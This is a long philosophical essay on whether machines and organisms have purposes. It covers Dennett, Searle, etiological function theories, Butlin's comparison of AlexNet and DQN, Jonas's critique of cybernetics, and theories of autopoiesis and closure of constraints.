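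In a reply to his critics, Searle called such descriptions observer-relative. He contrasted them with intrinsic intentionality, "intentionality" being the property of being about or directed at something. A woman who wants to find her keys has a state directed at them, whatever anyone else says about her. The distinction fits the common feeling that a thermostat and a person differ even when the same words describe both. It helps less with unfamiliar cases, because Searle attributes intentionality to the causal powers of the brain but cannot say which powers these are.

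Dennett replied that human purposes are derived as well. He had written in *True Believers* that evolution designed people to want what they ought to want. In a later essay, *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), he imagined someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect his hibernating body until then. The robot would have to find energy, avoid dangers and make plans he had never thought of. If its purposes are still only derived from his, Dennett argued, then ours are derived from our genes, since evolution designed us to preserve them.

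The comparison is not exact, because the sleeper wants to survive and genes do not want anything. Searle could say that genes have no purposes to pass on, so borrowed purposes must originate with us. But Dennett's reply shows that if evolution counts as a design process, being designed does not by itself rule out having purposes. It does not settle whether the thermostat has any.

### What opening the machine could add

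The accounts agree about people and differ about the machines:

| Account | Thermostat | Robot with a stored table | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett: predictable by attributing goals | Has a goal, in a minimal way | Has goals, unless we add his limit on searching | Has goals |
| Block's argument, adapted to purpose | Left open | Has no purpose of its own | Has purposes, and does not work from a table |
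| Woodfield: a state like a desire | Doubtful | Has none, unless some state in it is enough like a desire | Has purposes |
| Dretske: a state that causes movement because of what it indicates | Fails, since engineers made the connection | Fails, since programmers chose the entries | Passes, where learning made the connection |
| Searle: intrinsic intentionality | Observer-relative only | Observer-relative only | Intrinsic |

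Part of the disagreement about the thermostat may be about words. Tugby, in *Teleology*, says that thermostats are arguably goal-directed, but he does not think that scientists who explain things by their functions are implying that every goal-directed system is a purposeful agent.

An engineer who opened the robot could quickly see whether it works from a table and whether one stored value controls many different movements. We might learn less from looking inside an animal. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* points out that an animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different sensory inputs. A physiologist is unlikely to find anything common to all these episodes but absent from the rest of what the animal does. The episodes belong together because in each one the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some. If so, someone looking for the goal in the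 animal's brain would have to use its behaviour to work out which brain events to group together.

Even a single stored value needs interpreting. Dennett notes that a thermostat's control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if attached to different equipment. Its setting represents a temperature only because the sensor responds to the warmth of the room and the switch controls a boiler. He concludes that an inner feature can be a representation only through its role in regulating behaviour.

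More complicated systems leave less room for rival interpretations. If the thermostat could also see people shivering, buy its own fuel and check the weather stripping, we could not simply attach it to a train. Dennett borrows a comparison from the computer scientist John McCarthy. A short coded message may have several unrelated solutions, but a longer one is less likely to.

However, a system's complexity does not help us tell what it seeks from what it avoids. If we opened the robot that always presses the left button, we might find a 1 stored for left, a 0 stored for right, and a circuit that selects the larger number. The numbers could be rewards or costs, and the same is true of a machine with a million buttons. To rule out costs, we have to assume, as Dennett does from the start, that a system is mostly good at getting what it wants.

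## Purpose as a product of evolution or design

Someone who inspects a robot and cannot tell whether a stored number is a reward or a penalty can still ask the engineer who put it there. The heart has no engineer, but it has an evolutionary history, and since the 1970s many philosophers have held that this history makes pumping blood the heart's function, rather than making a thumping sound. Their accounts are etiological, meaning that a thing's function or purpose depends on the causes that explain why it is there. Two biologists had earlier tried to justify talk of ends in a different way, although both also gave natural selection a large role.

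### Turtles and programs

Colin Pittendrigh, a biologist who studied behaviour, complained in 1958 that his colleagues would say a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore *to* lay them. They feared that the second sentence implied backward causation. Pittendrigh thought it only described what the turtle was doing, and he proposed the word "teleonomic" for end-directed systems, so that nobody would suspect a biologist of meaning anything more. (The psychologist Floyd Allport had used the word in 1937 for much the same reason, though Nahas finds no evidence that Pittendrigh knew this.)

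Pittendrigh thought that anything organised, even an army or a tidy room, is organised with respect to some end. The ends of living things are survival and reproduction, and a biologist can often see what a feature contributes to them without knowing anything about the animal's ancestors. History matters when we ask how such an improbable arrangement arose, and Pittendrigh answered that natural selection had accumulated the necessary information in the genes. For him, history explains why end-directed things exist, but it is not what makes them end-directed.

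As Okasha notes, the biologists who adopted the word "teleonomic" did not all define it the same way. In 1961, Ernst Mayr restricted it to systems that run on a program. By 1974 he preferred to apply it to processes. *A Selection of Passages from Ernst Mayr* (Junger, 1993) includes his definition of a teleonomic process as one that "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program". Mayr excluded a stone falling to the bottom of a well and a red-hot iron cooling to room temperature, because no program controls either process. He included a bird's migration, which Perry had classed as automatic. The bird's genetic program exists before the bird sets off, so nothing in the future has to cause the flight. Mayr also wrote that it was "quite immaterial" whether a program came from gradual selection, learning or a single lucky mutation.

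Pittendrigh wrote to Mayr that the 1943 paper had significantly affected his thinking, and he believed that engineers had made it acceptable to talk about ends by building machines that seek them. Mayr said that concepts from cybernetics had finally produced a breakthrough. But Nahas argues that neither man kept the main features of the 1943 account, its behavioural definition of purpose and its comparison with self-steering machines. Pittendrigh applied his term "teleonomic" to anything organised, however it behaves, and compared organisms with artefacts in general. Mayr located the goal in the organism's genes and thought that feedback only helps to carry out the genetic program. He pointed out that a person, not the thermostat, chooses the temperature of a house, and that a naval officer chooses the torpedo's target.

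According to Nahas, they shared the 1943 paper's aim of avoiding backward causation, and also its difficulty in saying whose purpose a thing has. If the torpedo's target is the officer's because he chose it, the bird's destination would seem to belong to whatever wrote its program. Evolution produced that program, but Mayr firmly denied that evolution has goals, so the bird's goal cannot come from evolution. Nahas concludes that the idea of a program cannot explain intrinsic purpose, because a program is by definition designed.

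Mayr could drop the comparison with computers and say only that the genes are a material structure that exists before the process and controls it. But he would need to explain why the shape of a bowl is not also a program, since it exists before a ball rolls in it and controls where the ball goes.

### Wright's formula

The philosopher Larry Wright put history into the definition itself. In 1973 he proposed that "the function of *X* is *Z*" means:

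(a) *X* is there because it does *Z*, and

(b) *Z* is a consequence of *X*'s being there.

Circulating blood meets both of Wright's conditions for being the heart's function. Animals have hearts because hearts circulate blood (a), and blood circulates as a consequence of the heart's being there (b). The thumping is also a consequence, but it does not explain why animals have hearts, so it fails (a). Wright needed (b) to exclude cases such as oxygen, which is in the blood because it combines with haemoglobin. We would not call this the oxygen's function, because combining with haemoglobin is how the oxygen gets into the blood, not a result of its being there.

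Wright intended the formula to cover artefacts as well. For example, a thermostat has a switch because the switch turns on the boiler. In *Teleological Explanations* (1976), he analysed behaviour similarly, proposing that an animal does *B* for the sake of *G* if *B* tends to bring about *G* and occurs because it has that tendency. Perry and Charles Taylor had wanted a very similar analysis.

Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's article with decisively reorienting the debate, and describes much of the later work as a refinement of his idea, even where later writers disagree. The idea needed refining because Wright's use of the word "because" admits too many cases as functions. Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist whose laser is connected to a supply of chlorine by a rubber hose. The hose breaks, and the gas knocks the scientist out before he can mend it. The release of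 gas is a consequence of the break, and the break is still there because it releases gas, so on Wright's account releasing gas should be its function. Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, repeats a simpler example from Bedau, in which a stick floating down a river is pinned against a rock by the backwash it creates.

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander dealt with such cases by specifying the kind of history a function requires. Under the resulting selected-effect theory, a trait's function is roughly the effect for which natural selection preserved it in earlier members of the line. The broken hose and the stick have no ancestors, so they have no functions of this kind.

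Bedau describes a case that is harder for this theory to handle. Some clay crystals replicate, and populations of them can meet the conditions for natural selection. Hardly anyone thinks that a crystal has ends, although its features may have spread because of their effects. A defender can accept that crystals have functions in a very thin sense, or can say that purpose also requires something besides selection, such as being alive, in which case selection is only part of what purpose is.

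### A leaking valve and a new use for nectar

Suppose a baby is born with a heart valve that has never closed properly. Wright's formula, read literally, gives this valve no function, because nothing it does explains why it is there. The selected-effect theory correctly gives it the function of stopping blood from flowing backwards, because earlier valves of this kind did so and that is why babies have them. The valve is therefore defective. Millikan thought it important that a thing may be unable to perform its proper function, and she defined such functions by reference to history "rather than merely to present properties or dispositions".

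An observer of this valve would see only blood leaking through it. The valve would leak in any other circumstances too, so considering them does not help. She could call it abnormal by comparing it with other people's valves, but if a disease damaged every valve in the world, leaking would become normal even though the valves were still defective. This is the best argument for including history in an account of purpose.

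The theory also distinguishes a function from a lucky benefit. Doctors can diagnose illness by listening to the heart, but that is not the heart's function, because hearts did not spread for that reason. Basl and Sandler, in *The good of non-sentient entities*, describe a case in which a new predator eats nectar, stops flowers from producing pollen, and kills any flower that has no nectar. Nectar now keeps a flower alive by feeding the predator, but they hold that it is still for attracting pollinators, because that is why today's flowers make it.

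This seems right in the predator's first year. But if the plants survived for a thousand generations by spreading through runners, their descendants would have nectar because it had fed the predator. The nectar's function ought then to have changed, even though a visitor might see the same thing as in the first year.

### A flower made by chance

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, producing an exact physical copy of him. Basl and Sandler instead imagine an "instant" flower that matches an ordinary one in every detail. It makes nectar, attracts pollinators and turns sunlight into food. But nothing selected its parts for doing these things, so on an etiological account these activities have no purpose.

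If this is correct, neither behaviour nor structure determines purpose. Like the trained rat and its accidental copy, the two flowers differ only in their pasts, so an observer could not tell them apart even by testing them in every soil and climate and mapping every cell.

Mayr's definition gives a different answer. The instant flower has the same genes as its twin, so if those genes are a program, its growth is just as teleonomic. The coincidence that produced the flower is irrelevant, as a lucky mutation would be. Pittendrigh could also call the flower teleonomic, since it is as well organised as its twin.

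Basl and Sandler admit that it is intuitive to treat identical things alike. They accept the odd result because they know of no other account that explains, without appeal to anyone's wishes, why sunlight is good for a maple and acid rain is bad for it. This defence depends on there being no rival account, and philosophers who base functions on self-maintenance think they have one. Basl and Sandler also allow that there are several kinds of function. The instant flower's nectar could have a function in the sense that it plays a part in how the flower works, but they deny that this gives it a purpose.

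The result is harder to accept for Davidson's double. Suppose he climbs out of the swamp, walks to Davidson's house and searches the sewing box until he finds a pin. Millikan said in 1984 that an accidental double of a person would have no beliefs or intentions, which implies that he would not be looking for a pin. She could add that our intuitions are unreliable here, because in real life anything that behaves so intelligently has a long history of selection and learning. That is true, and it is also why the etiological account makes little difference to biologists in practice. Chance does not produce flowers, so the close fit between a flower and its pollinators is excellent evidence of selection, although on the etiological account the fit is only evidence of a purpose and does not constitute one.

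### Machines that people design and train

An artefact's history includes somebody's intentions, and it is not obvious which intentions give it a function. Boorse imagined a man who kicks a barking dog and breaks its leg in order to hurt it. The fracture is there because the man wanted the pain it causes, but it sounds wrong to call causing pain the fracture's function. Basl and Sandler reply that a thing can function *as* something without having that function, as when somebody in a hurry props a door open with a laptop. They admit that they know of no developed theory of which intentions give a thing a function, and they accept that if researchers broke the legs of a group of dogs to study pain in the brain, the fractures would have that purpose.

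New inventions are a further problem for the etiological account, which can't explain the switch in the first thermostat by the success of earlier thermostat switches. The switch was there because somebody expected it to work, much as the idea of rent led Kant's landlord to build a house. For a new invention, then, the etiological account gives the same answer as the old notion of extrinsic purpose.

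Breeders select plants and animals for what those organisms have actually done. People bred blueberry bushes, which natural selection had already shaped, for tastier and more plentiful fruit. The bush therefore has ends from both natural selection and breeding, and these can conflict. Natural selection favours fruit that spreads seeds, while a breeder might prefer seedless fruit.

Training is more like breeding than design. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) uses training to distinguish having a goal from having a function, by comparing two programs. AlexNet learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. After each picture, the training process compared its answer with the correct label and adjusted the program slightly. DQN learned to play Atari video games with only the score as feedback. Each program learned to connect an inner state to an output because of what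 that state indicates, so both meet Dretske's conditions for action. But Butlin thinks only DQN has goals.

His reason lies in how DQN learns. It estimates the value of each possible action *a* in each situation *s*, written *Q*(*s*, *a*), and after acting it corrects the estimate by an error:

error = *R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

*R* is the reward the program has just received, *γ* makes later rewards count for a little less, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation. Suppose the program can take either a coin worth 2 points, which ends the game, or a key worth nothing, which opens a door worth 10. All the estimates start at 0, *γ* is 0.9, and for simplicity the program corrects the whole error each time. When it first opens the door, the error is 10 + 0 − 0, so the value of opening the door becomes 10. The next time it takes the key, the error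 is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0, so the value of taking the key becomes 9. The coin is worth only 2, so from then on the program takes the key.

DQN therefore takes the key because of what taking it leads to, as Wright's analysis of behaviour requires. AlexNet does nothing like this, since its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. Butlin says AlexNet has the function of classifying pictures, much as a heart has a function without being an agent.

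The programmers chose to count the score as reward, so their intentions play a part here too, but they need not have thought of the key. DQN came to favour the key because points followed, whereas the thermostat is wired as it is because of what an engineer expected. There is therefore a stronger case for saying that DQN has the goal of getting the key than for saying that the thermostat has a goal, though the case is not obviously stronger for DQN's goal of getting points. This also means that if someone typed random numbers into a computer and happened to reproduce DQN exactly, the copy would play just as well but, by Butlin's standard, have no goals.

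### Could a wheelbarrow have a good of its own?

If selection gives things ends, it may also make some things good or bad for them. Basl and Sandler set out the argument for plants roughly as follows:

1. A plant's parts and processes are there because selection favoured their effects.
2. Anything whose parts and processes have such a history is organised toward ends.
3. Anything organised toward ends has a good of its own, which depends on what helps or hinders it in reaching them.
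4. So plants have a good of their own.

However, a wheelbarrow has two handles about three feet apart because somebody selected them for what they do. The second and third premises do not specify who or what did the selecting, so they imply that the wheelbarrow also has a good of its own.

Basl and Sandler find no way to exclude artefacts from the things that have a good of their own. Plants are alive and artefacts are not, but that doesn't explain why the difference matters. Plants respond to changes and repair themselves, but a computer also speeds up its fan when it gets hot. The philosopher Paul Taylor held that a machine's goals derive from people, while a living thing's are original. Basl and Sandler reply that if parents shape their child to want to be a musician, the goal is still the child's, even though the parents' intentions explain it. They conclude that artefacts have a good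 of their own, and suggest that being left soaking in water would be bad for iron pans even if humans were extinct.

The comparison between the musician and a wheelbarrow is weak, because the child wants to play and a wheelbarrow has no desires. Basl and Sandler also say that what matters is how a thing is organised, not why it came to be organised that way. But on their own account, whether a thing is organised toward an end depends on how it came to be. They can reply that some history of selection is essential but the kind of selection is not. Critics may fairly ask why having such a history should matter so much when the kind of selection matters so little.

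They soften the conclusion by adding that a good of one's own need not matter morally. Synthetic biology makes the issue harder to avoid because it produces things that are both organisms and artefacts, as Basl argues in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*. One example is bacteria engineered to make an ingredient for a malaria drug. In a later book, Basl turned the argument against people who give every living thing moral status. If these people reject the aetiological account, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Death of the Ethic of Life* explains, they lose what Basl considers the only basis for saying that anything is good for a plant. If they accept it, they must extend the same status to artefacts, which Basl thinks nobody will want to do.

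The philosopher Gary Varner replies that only natural selection gives a thing a good of its own. Moosavi objects that Varner does not explain why the kind of selection should matter, and that his rule would deny synthetic organisms a good of their own. Moosavi instead denies that a thing with a purpose must benefit when that purpose is fulfilled. Eyes are for seeing, but the person benefits from seeing, not the eyes. An exercise routine is meant to make someone fitter, but the routine itself does not benefit if it works. More generally, an effect that caused something to exist need not be good for that thing or for anyone else.

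Dog breeding gives another reason to doubt that step. Breeders selected pugs for flat faces because buyers liked them. By the etiological account, a pug's face is partly for pleasing buyers, and by the third premise, pleasing them is good for the pug, even though its flat face may make it struggle to breathe. Basl and Sandler could reply that breathing is also one of the pug's ends, and an older one, so the flat face is good for the pug in one way and bad in another, but it is hard to see how the face is good for the dog at all.

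Moosavi defends the link between having a function and having a good of one's own only on the assumption that functions cannot be reduced to value-free facts, such as facts about selection, and acknowledges that this version of the argument has its own limits. Someone who accepts the objection to Basl and Sandler can still keep their second premise and hold that a wheelbarrow is for carrying earth, even though this does the wheelbarrow no good.

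## Serving a purpose and having one

A sheepdog that drives a flock into a pen serves the farmer's purpose, and it may also have purposes of its own, such as chasing things that run. The farmer's crook serves the same purpose but has none of its own. In "A Critique of Cybernetics" (1953), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that the homing torpedo is like the crook in this respect, and that the founders of cybernetics had mistaken serving the navy's purpose for having one.

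Jonas had studied under Martin Heidegger in Germany and emigrated before the war. Nahas thinks he probably learned of cybernetics in Canada from the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy. *Naturalized Teleology* (Sachs, 2023) examines Jonas's attack on cybernetics and accepts part of it. According to Sachs, Jonas left the engineering of signals and feedback to specialists and objected to the philosophical claim that the same concepts apply identically, and not just by analogy, to machines, animals and thought. He called the vocabulary of cybernetics "intentionally ambiguous and metaphorical", because it let people move words back and forth between a machine and its maker. The physiologist Ralph Gerard, who took part in the cyberneticians' own conferences, had a similar worry. He told them that they had begun in an "as if" spirit and then slipped into an "is" idiom while saying much the same things.

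### Running down and dying

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defined a goal as a final condition of a certain kind, and Jonas took "final" literally. On that reading, a clock's goal would be to run down, since it ends up with its spring unwound. An organism ends up dead, so death would be its goal, and everything a cat does to stay alive would be an indirect means to that goal.

Rosenblueth and colleagues could answer from their 1943 text. They held that reaching a goal requires signals from the goal at some time to direct the behaviour, and no signal from the unwound state directs the clock. If somebody rewinds the clock, it does nothing to run down sooner. Similarly, a cat rescued from drowning does not try to drown again.

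This answer works for behaviour controlled by negative feedback, but it makes the word "final" unnecessary. The ship is the torpedo's goal because the torpedo's error controls its rudder, whether or not the torpedo reaches the ship. A thermostat may hold a room at 20 degrees for years without reaching a final condition. The answer is weaker where there is no feedback. Like the clock, the light-blind machine that the 1943 paper counted as purposeful receives no signals from its goal, so excluding the clock would require some other reason.

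Jonas had another reason to dislike the definition, because an animal never finishes staying alive. In 1968 he wrote that "'To be' is the organism's intrinsic goal." A definition based on reaching an end point fits a torpedo, but it fits a cat only while the cat is pursuing something.

### The pilot in the torpedo

Jonas's best-known argument asks where in the torpedo its purpose could be. It goes roughly as follows:

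1. Each part of the torpedo follows its own mechanical course. The battery runs down, the rudder turns when a motor pushes it, and no part is trying to reach the ship.
2. So if the torpedo has a purpose, the purpose must belong to the whole.
3. Suppose that a human pilot steers it instead. The purpose is then the pilot's alone, and the hull and motor are only her instruments.
4. Now replace the pilot with a device that moves the rudder in response to the same readings.
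5. The device is just one more mechanical part. It would be strange if putting it in the pilot's place spread a purpose over the whole machine.

Three years earlier, Rosenblueth and Wiener had given an answer of sorts with their driverless car, but they assumed that we can recognise purpose from the act alone, which Jonas denied.

Their defenders can do better by questioning the third step. A ship and her captain can both be making for Lisbon. A behaviourist can likewise say that the piloted torpedo and its pilot are both directed at the enemy ship. On this view, the goal does not spread to the whole torpedo when the device replaces the pilot, because the whole already had it.

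The first step would also rule out purpose in the pilot, because it depends on the idea that a whole can have no purpose unless one of its parts does. Each of the pilot's nerve cells follows its own chemical course, and none of them is trying to reach the ship. Jonas did believe that a living body is a different kind of whole from a torpedo, but the example of the pilot relies on this belief without supporting it.

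So the argument shows that an observer can learn little from the torpedo's track about whose purpose directs it, but not that the torpedo lacks a purpose. Someone on the target ship could correctly conclude that the torpedo was pursuing the ship without knowing whether anyone was inside the torpedo. If the torpedo turned away from a hospital ship, the observer might infer that a pilot had recognised the ship, but a designer could build a device to do that too.

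Jonas made his position harder to defend by allowing that a pilot who merely follows orders acts as a robot, and that the purpose is then the commander's. Most wartime pilots follow orders, but an obedient pilot still means to hit the ship. Like the sheepdog, she has a purpose of her own while serving someone else's. Jonas used the example to set up a regress. If the commander's purpose explains the pilot's, something must explain the commander's, and he thought the explanations stop only at "ultimate concerns; the ends by which we live".

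### Information and wanting

A hungry cat that sees a mouse on its left turns left, while a well-fed cat may see the same mouse and go to sleep. Jonas concluded from such cases that information guides action only in a being that already wants something. Someone who describes an animal by its inputs and outputs tacitly assumes a purpose "interposed between them".

He was right that the input is not enough, but a machine can also contain something that makes the difference. Suppose a heating system has a timer that sets the reference value to 20 degrees by day and 15 at night, and the sensor reads 17:

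by day: error = 20 − 17 = 3, so the boiler is on

at night: error = 15 − 17 = −2, so the boiler is off

The same reading produces two different results because a state inside the system has changed. A defender of the 1943 account can say that hunger works the same way in the cat. This answers Jonas's argument as he put it, but the goal then depends on an inner state as well as on behaviour, as it does with cruise control.

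Jonas also argued that cybernetics cannot make sense of failure. When the patient with purpose tremor spills his water, Jonas considers it a failure because the patient wants to drink. As Nahas explains, the tremor matters to the patient in relation to that goal, which is why we call him a patient.

The defenders can answer this only in part. Feedback explains how something can fall short, but not how falling short can be bad for it. Every reference value sets a standard, so a steering engine that keeps swinging past its heading has failed by the standard of that heading. But if the swings wreck the ship, that is bad for the crew, not for the steering engine.

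It is less clear whether purpose requires this second kind of failure. Someone who throws a ball of paper at a wastepaper basket and misses may not mind, but she was still aiming at the basket. Jonas could reply that a person who never minded anything would have no aims. That is plausible, but it needs its own argument.

### The theorist's own purposes

Jonas complained that cyberneticians exempt themselves from their theory. They describe other people's purposes as feedback but write as if they themselves had purposes in the ordinary sense. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wanted to understand purpose and to persuade their readers. They gave reasons for their claims and did not present their own essay as the product of error-correcting mechanisms.

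The obvious reply is that they could have included themselves. A physiologist's theory of digestion also applies to the physiologist, and this doesn't weaken the theory. Later cyberneticians embraced the idea. In 1968 the anthropologist Margaret Mead proposed that the new American Society for Cybernetics organise itself on cybernetic principles. The movement that followed, second-order cybernetics, treated the people who study a system as systems too. Glanville (2004), in *The purpose of second-order cybernetics*, describes it as cybernetics examined in a cybernetic manner.

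That answers a charge of inconsistency, since nothing in the theory prevents its authors from applying it to themselves, but it does not explain how feedback could account for a theorist's purposes. According to Nahas, the movement became absorbed in questions about observation and knowledge, and never developed an account of purpose comparable to the one from 1943. One difficulty is that a thermostat compares a reading with a setting, whereas a theorist who wants to know the truth has evidence but no separate copy of the truth to check it against. Most theories of the mind face this difficulty in some form, so it is not a particular objection to cybernetics.

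Jonas's complaint is stronger against the 1943 paper's appeal to our awareness of voluntary activity. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow relied on knowing their own purposes from the inside to introduce the concept of purpose, but not to apply it to anything else.

### What a torpedo does not need

According to Jonas, only living things have needs. An animal exists only as long as it keeps exchanging material with its surroundings, and it soon dies if it stops breathing, whereas a torpedo can lie in a rack for a year and still be a torpedo. Jonas called the organism's condition "needful freedom". An organism is free in that it keeps its own form while its matter comes and goes, and needful in that it must keep finding more. Food therefore matters to a cat in a way that the enemy ship does not matter to the torpedo, which is destroyed when it reaches the ship.

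Someone might answer by building a robot that looks for a socket whenever its battery runs low. That is not a need in Jonas's sense, since a robot with a flat battery is intact and will work again once somebody charges it. A nuclear power station comes closer. If the reactor powers its own cooling pumps and there is no backup, it will melt when the pumps stop, so the station has to keep them running to go on existing. Yet few people would say it has a stake in whether it survives. Some living things can also stop without dying, such as the tardigrade, a tiny animal that can dry out, suspend nearly all its activity for years and revive when it gets wet.

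These cases show that having to act to survive is not quite the property Jonas was looking for. He could add that an organism makes its own parts, whereas the power station does not make its own pumps. Later theories of purpose build on that difference.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow could reply more simply by granting that only organisms have needs and denying that purposes depend on needs. The difference in needs could be one of the "deep differences" they expected functional study to reveal. People have many purposes that meet no need, and a hunger striker pursues one despite needing food. Jonas could answer that only a creature with needs could have come to have such purposes. That may be true of every creature we know, but it concerns the origin of purposes, and a torpedo might still have a purpose with a different origin.

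The reply therefore succeeds unless a purpose has to matter to whatever has it. Jonas thought it must, and much of his case against the torpedo having a purpose depends on this premise.

### Evidence from one's own case

Jonas supports the premise by appealing to first-person experience. In another essay, "Is God a Mathematician?", he imagined a bodiless observer who knew all of physics. This observer could account for every particle that enters or leaves an animal, but would have no reason to regard the animal as a single individual that exists for its own sake. Jonas wrote that "life can be known only by life", and he thought we do have such a reason because we are living bodies and know from the inside what that is like.

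He called this "scientific high treason", since scientists try not to read human experience into nature. But the only alternative he saw was to accept a purely mechanical view of everything, including people.

An intermediate position is to accept people's experience as evidence of their own purposes without extending it to amoebas. Applying it to anything else requires a likeness to us, and we resemble amoebas in having a metabolism and homing torpedoes in correcting our course. A hungry person walking to the kitchen has a need and is also steering toward something. Her experience does not show which of these an amoeba or a torpedo must share with her to have a purpose.

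Other philosophers reject the evidence altogether. Sachs reports that Villalobos and Ward accuse Jonas of "an antiscientific anthropomorphism" for starting from human self-knowledge and applying it to all of life. If they are right, some of his arguments are weakened more than others. The objection about clocks and death still stands, because it concerns only the wording of a definition. The argument about wanting is reduced to the claim that some inner state must set the goal, and a timer meets that condition. An experimenter can still check whether a thing falls apart when it stops working, as the argument about needs proposes, but that argument loses the claim that falling apart matters to the thing.

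Sachs thinks the part an experimenter can check is the important one. He agrees with Jonas that the feedback loops of early cybernetics do not explain the purposes of organisms. But he denies that only inner experience can establish that such purposes are real, because he thinks science can describe how an organism maintains itself.

### New norms and growing crystals

Two French philosophers drew a similar contrast between organisms and machines but relied less on inner experience. Georges Canguilhem, who had also trained in medicine, thought that self-regulating machines do not change the basic relation between people and machines. In an essay that began as a 1947 lecture, Canguilhem (1992, *Machine and Organism*) argued that such a device is one machine that people have attached to another, so people are still involved, but less directly.

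He concluded that machines are more purposive than organisms, because engineers design each machine for a narrow task, while a living organ can often take on a new task. He described an experiment in which the biologist Robert Courrier moved a placenta from a pregnant rabbit's uterus into its abdominal cavity, where it attached itself to the intestine. Courrier also removed the ovaries. The placentas still in the uterus aborted, but the one on the intestine came to term.

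Nahas connects this flexibility with Canguilhem's view of health as the ability to establish new norms. A patient with a tremor might learn to brace his elbow on the table, drink from half-full glasses and avoid crowded cafés, and so adopt a new way of living with narrower limits. A thermostat with a damaged sensor keeps regulating to the wrong temperature. Canguilhem held that only living things can be ill, whereas a machine is out of order only by somebody else's standards.

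Machines can change some of their targets too. The game-playing program that Butlin discusses came to seek a key because keys led to points, although it could not give up points as its goal. Canguilhem himself said that his conclusion holds "as long as" a machine cannot construct itself. An observer could test for new norms by damaging a system and seeing whether it returns to its old target or settles on another. But to tell a new norm from a breakdown, she would have to know whether the new target suited the damaged system, and so what counts as doing well for that system.

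Canguilhem's student Gilbert Simondon criticised cyberneticians for starting with a finished individual and not asking how anything becomes one. His example was a crystal growing from a seed in a solution that holds more dissolved material than it can stably keep. The crystal grows only at its surface, and stops when it has used up the excess. An organism goes on forming itself throughout, and preserves its capacity to do so. For Simondon, it keeps some things steady, such as its temperature, so that it can grow and change further, whereas a thermostat only keeps temperature steady. A machine does not form itself. It begins as separate ideas and principles, which engineers combine to produce some effect.

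Simondon invited Wiener to speak at a conference, and in *Technical Mentality* (Simondon, 2009) he credits cybernetics with a basic schema for "active adaptation", but his criticism of the field applies to the torpedo and its pilot. Whether the purpose belongs to the pilot, the steering device or the whole torpedo depends on what counts as one thing, and a behaviourist leaves that to the observer. Simondon thought that an organism settles this by its own activity. The torpedo's engineers settled it when they decided which parts to put together.

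## Self-maintenance as a source of purpose

A living cell builds the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, and the membrane holds together the chemicals that build it. Since the 1970s, biologists and philosophers have tried to base an account of purpose on this kind of self-production. If they succeed, an organism has a purpose because of how it works now, whatever its ancestry, and they can show this without Jonas's appeal to inner experience.

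### Living machines without goals

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed the idea in the early 1970s and called it autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "making". Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, define an autopoietic system as a network of processes that make and break down components, where these components:

1. continuously regenerate the network that produces them, and
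2. make the system a distinct unit in its surroundings.

A cell meets both conditions, but a car factory fails the first because cars do not build the factory. Nahas describes an autopoietic system as a homeostatic system whose controlled variable is its own unity. Unlike a thermostat, which keeps a room's temperature steady, a cell maintains the organisation that does the regulating.

Maturana and Varela nevertheless denied that cells have purposes. They argued that purpose belongs to an observer's description of a cell and plays no part in how the cell works. A biologist who knows which molecules produce which others can explain everything the cell does, and gains nothing by adding that the cell does it in order to live. Nahas thinks their position also reveals a gap in Jonas's case, because showing that organisms are organised differently from machines does not show that organisms have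 purposes.

Varela changed his mind after reading Jonas. In *Life after Kant*, published the year after Varela's death, he and Andreas Weber argue that a self-producing system has a purpose in two ways. It maintains its own identity, and by doing so it gives things around it a significance they would not otherwise have. Sucrose, for example, becomes food when a bacterium swims toward it and uses it to maintain itself; the chemistry of sucrose alone does not make it food.

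The definition of autopoiesis had not changed, but Nahas points out that the philosophy around it had, since Weber and Varela now accepted Jonas's argument that we recognise purpose in other living things because we know it from our own case. Anyone who rejects that argument has little reason to follow them. The sucrose example does not depend on Jonas's argument, because a biologist can check that the bacterium needs sugar and swims toward it. But the younger Varela could have replied that "food" is the biologist's word for this and explains nothing further.

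It is also unclear how far the idea extends beyond single cells. Weber and Varela say that an animal is not autopoietic in the way its cells are, but inherits their autonomy through its nervous system. This leaves out multicellular organisms without nervous systems, such as oak trees. García-Valdecasas argues in *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2021) that the criterion is also too broad, because autocatalysis, in which the product of a chemical reaction speeds up the same reaction, has the defining features of autopoiesis but no purpose. Weber and Varela could reply that a chemical spreading through a beaker is not a distinct unit, but they would then need to define a distinct unit precisely.

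### Closure of constraints

In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2014) argue that Maturana and Varela were wrong to abandon the concept of purpose, but that their notion of circular production was too loose to support it. In the water cycle, for example, rain feeds rivers, rivers fill lakes, and lakes evaporate into clouds that bring more rain, so each stage helps to produce the next and eventually itself. The philosopher Georg Toepfer accepts that this makes the water cycle teleological, but Mossio and Bich want a definition that excludes it.

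They distinguish processes from constraints. A constraint affects a process but stays unchanged for as long as the process takes. An enzyme speeds up a reaction and comes out of it intact, so it is a constraint, while the sugar that the reaction uses up is not. As Nahas reports the definition by Montévil and Mossio (2015), a set of constraints is closed if every member meets two conditions:

1. It depends directly on at least one other member.
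2. At least one other member depends directly on it.

A much simplified cell might have three constraints:

ribosomes → enzyme → membrane → ribosomes

Each arrow means "helps to produce or maintain". The ribosomes, which build the cell's proteins, make the enzyme. The enzyme makes fats for the membrane, and the membrane holds in the materials from which the cell makes new ribosomes. Food and energy must still come from outside, so the cell is closed only with respect to its constraints.

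The water cycle fails the test of self-maintenance because it does not produce the slope of the ground, which directs the rivers. Rivers do cut into their beds, but water would circulate even if they did not. The thermostat and the torpedo fail more simply, because none of their parts makes or maintains another.

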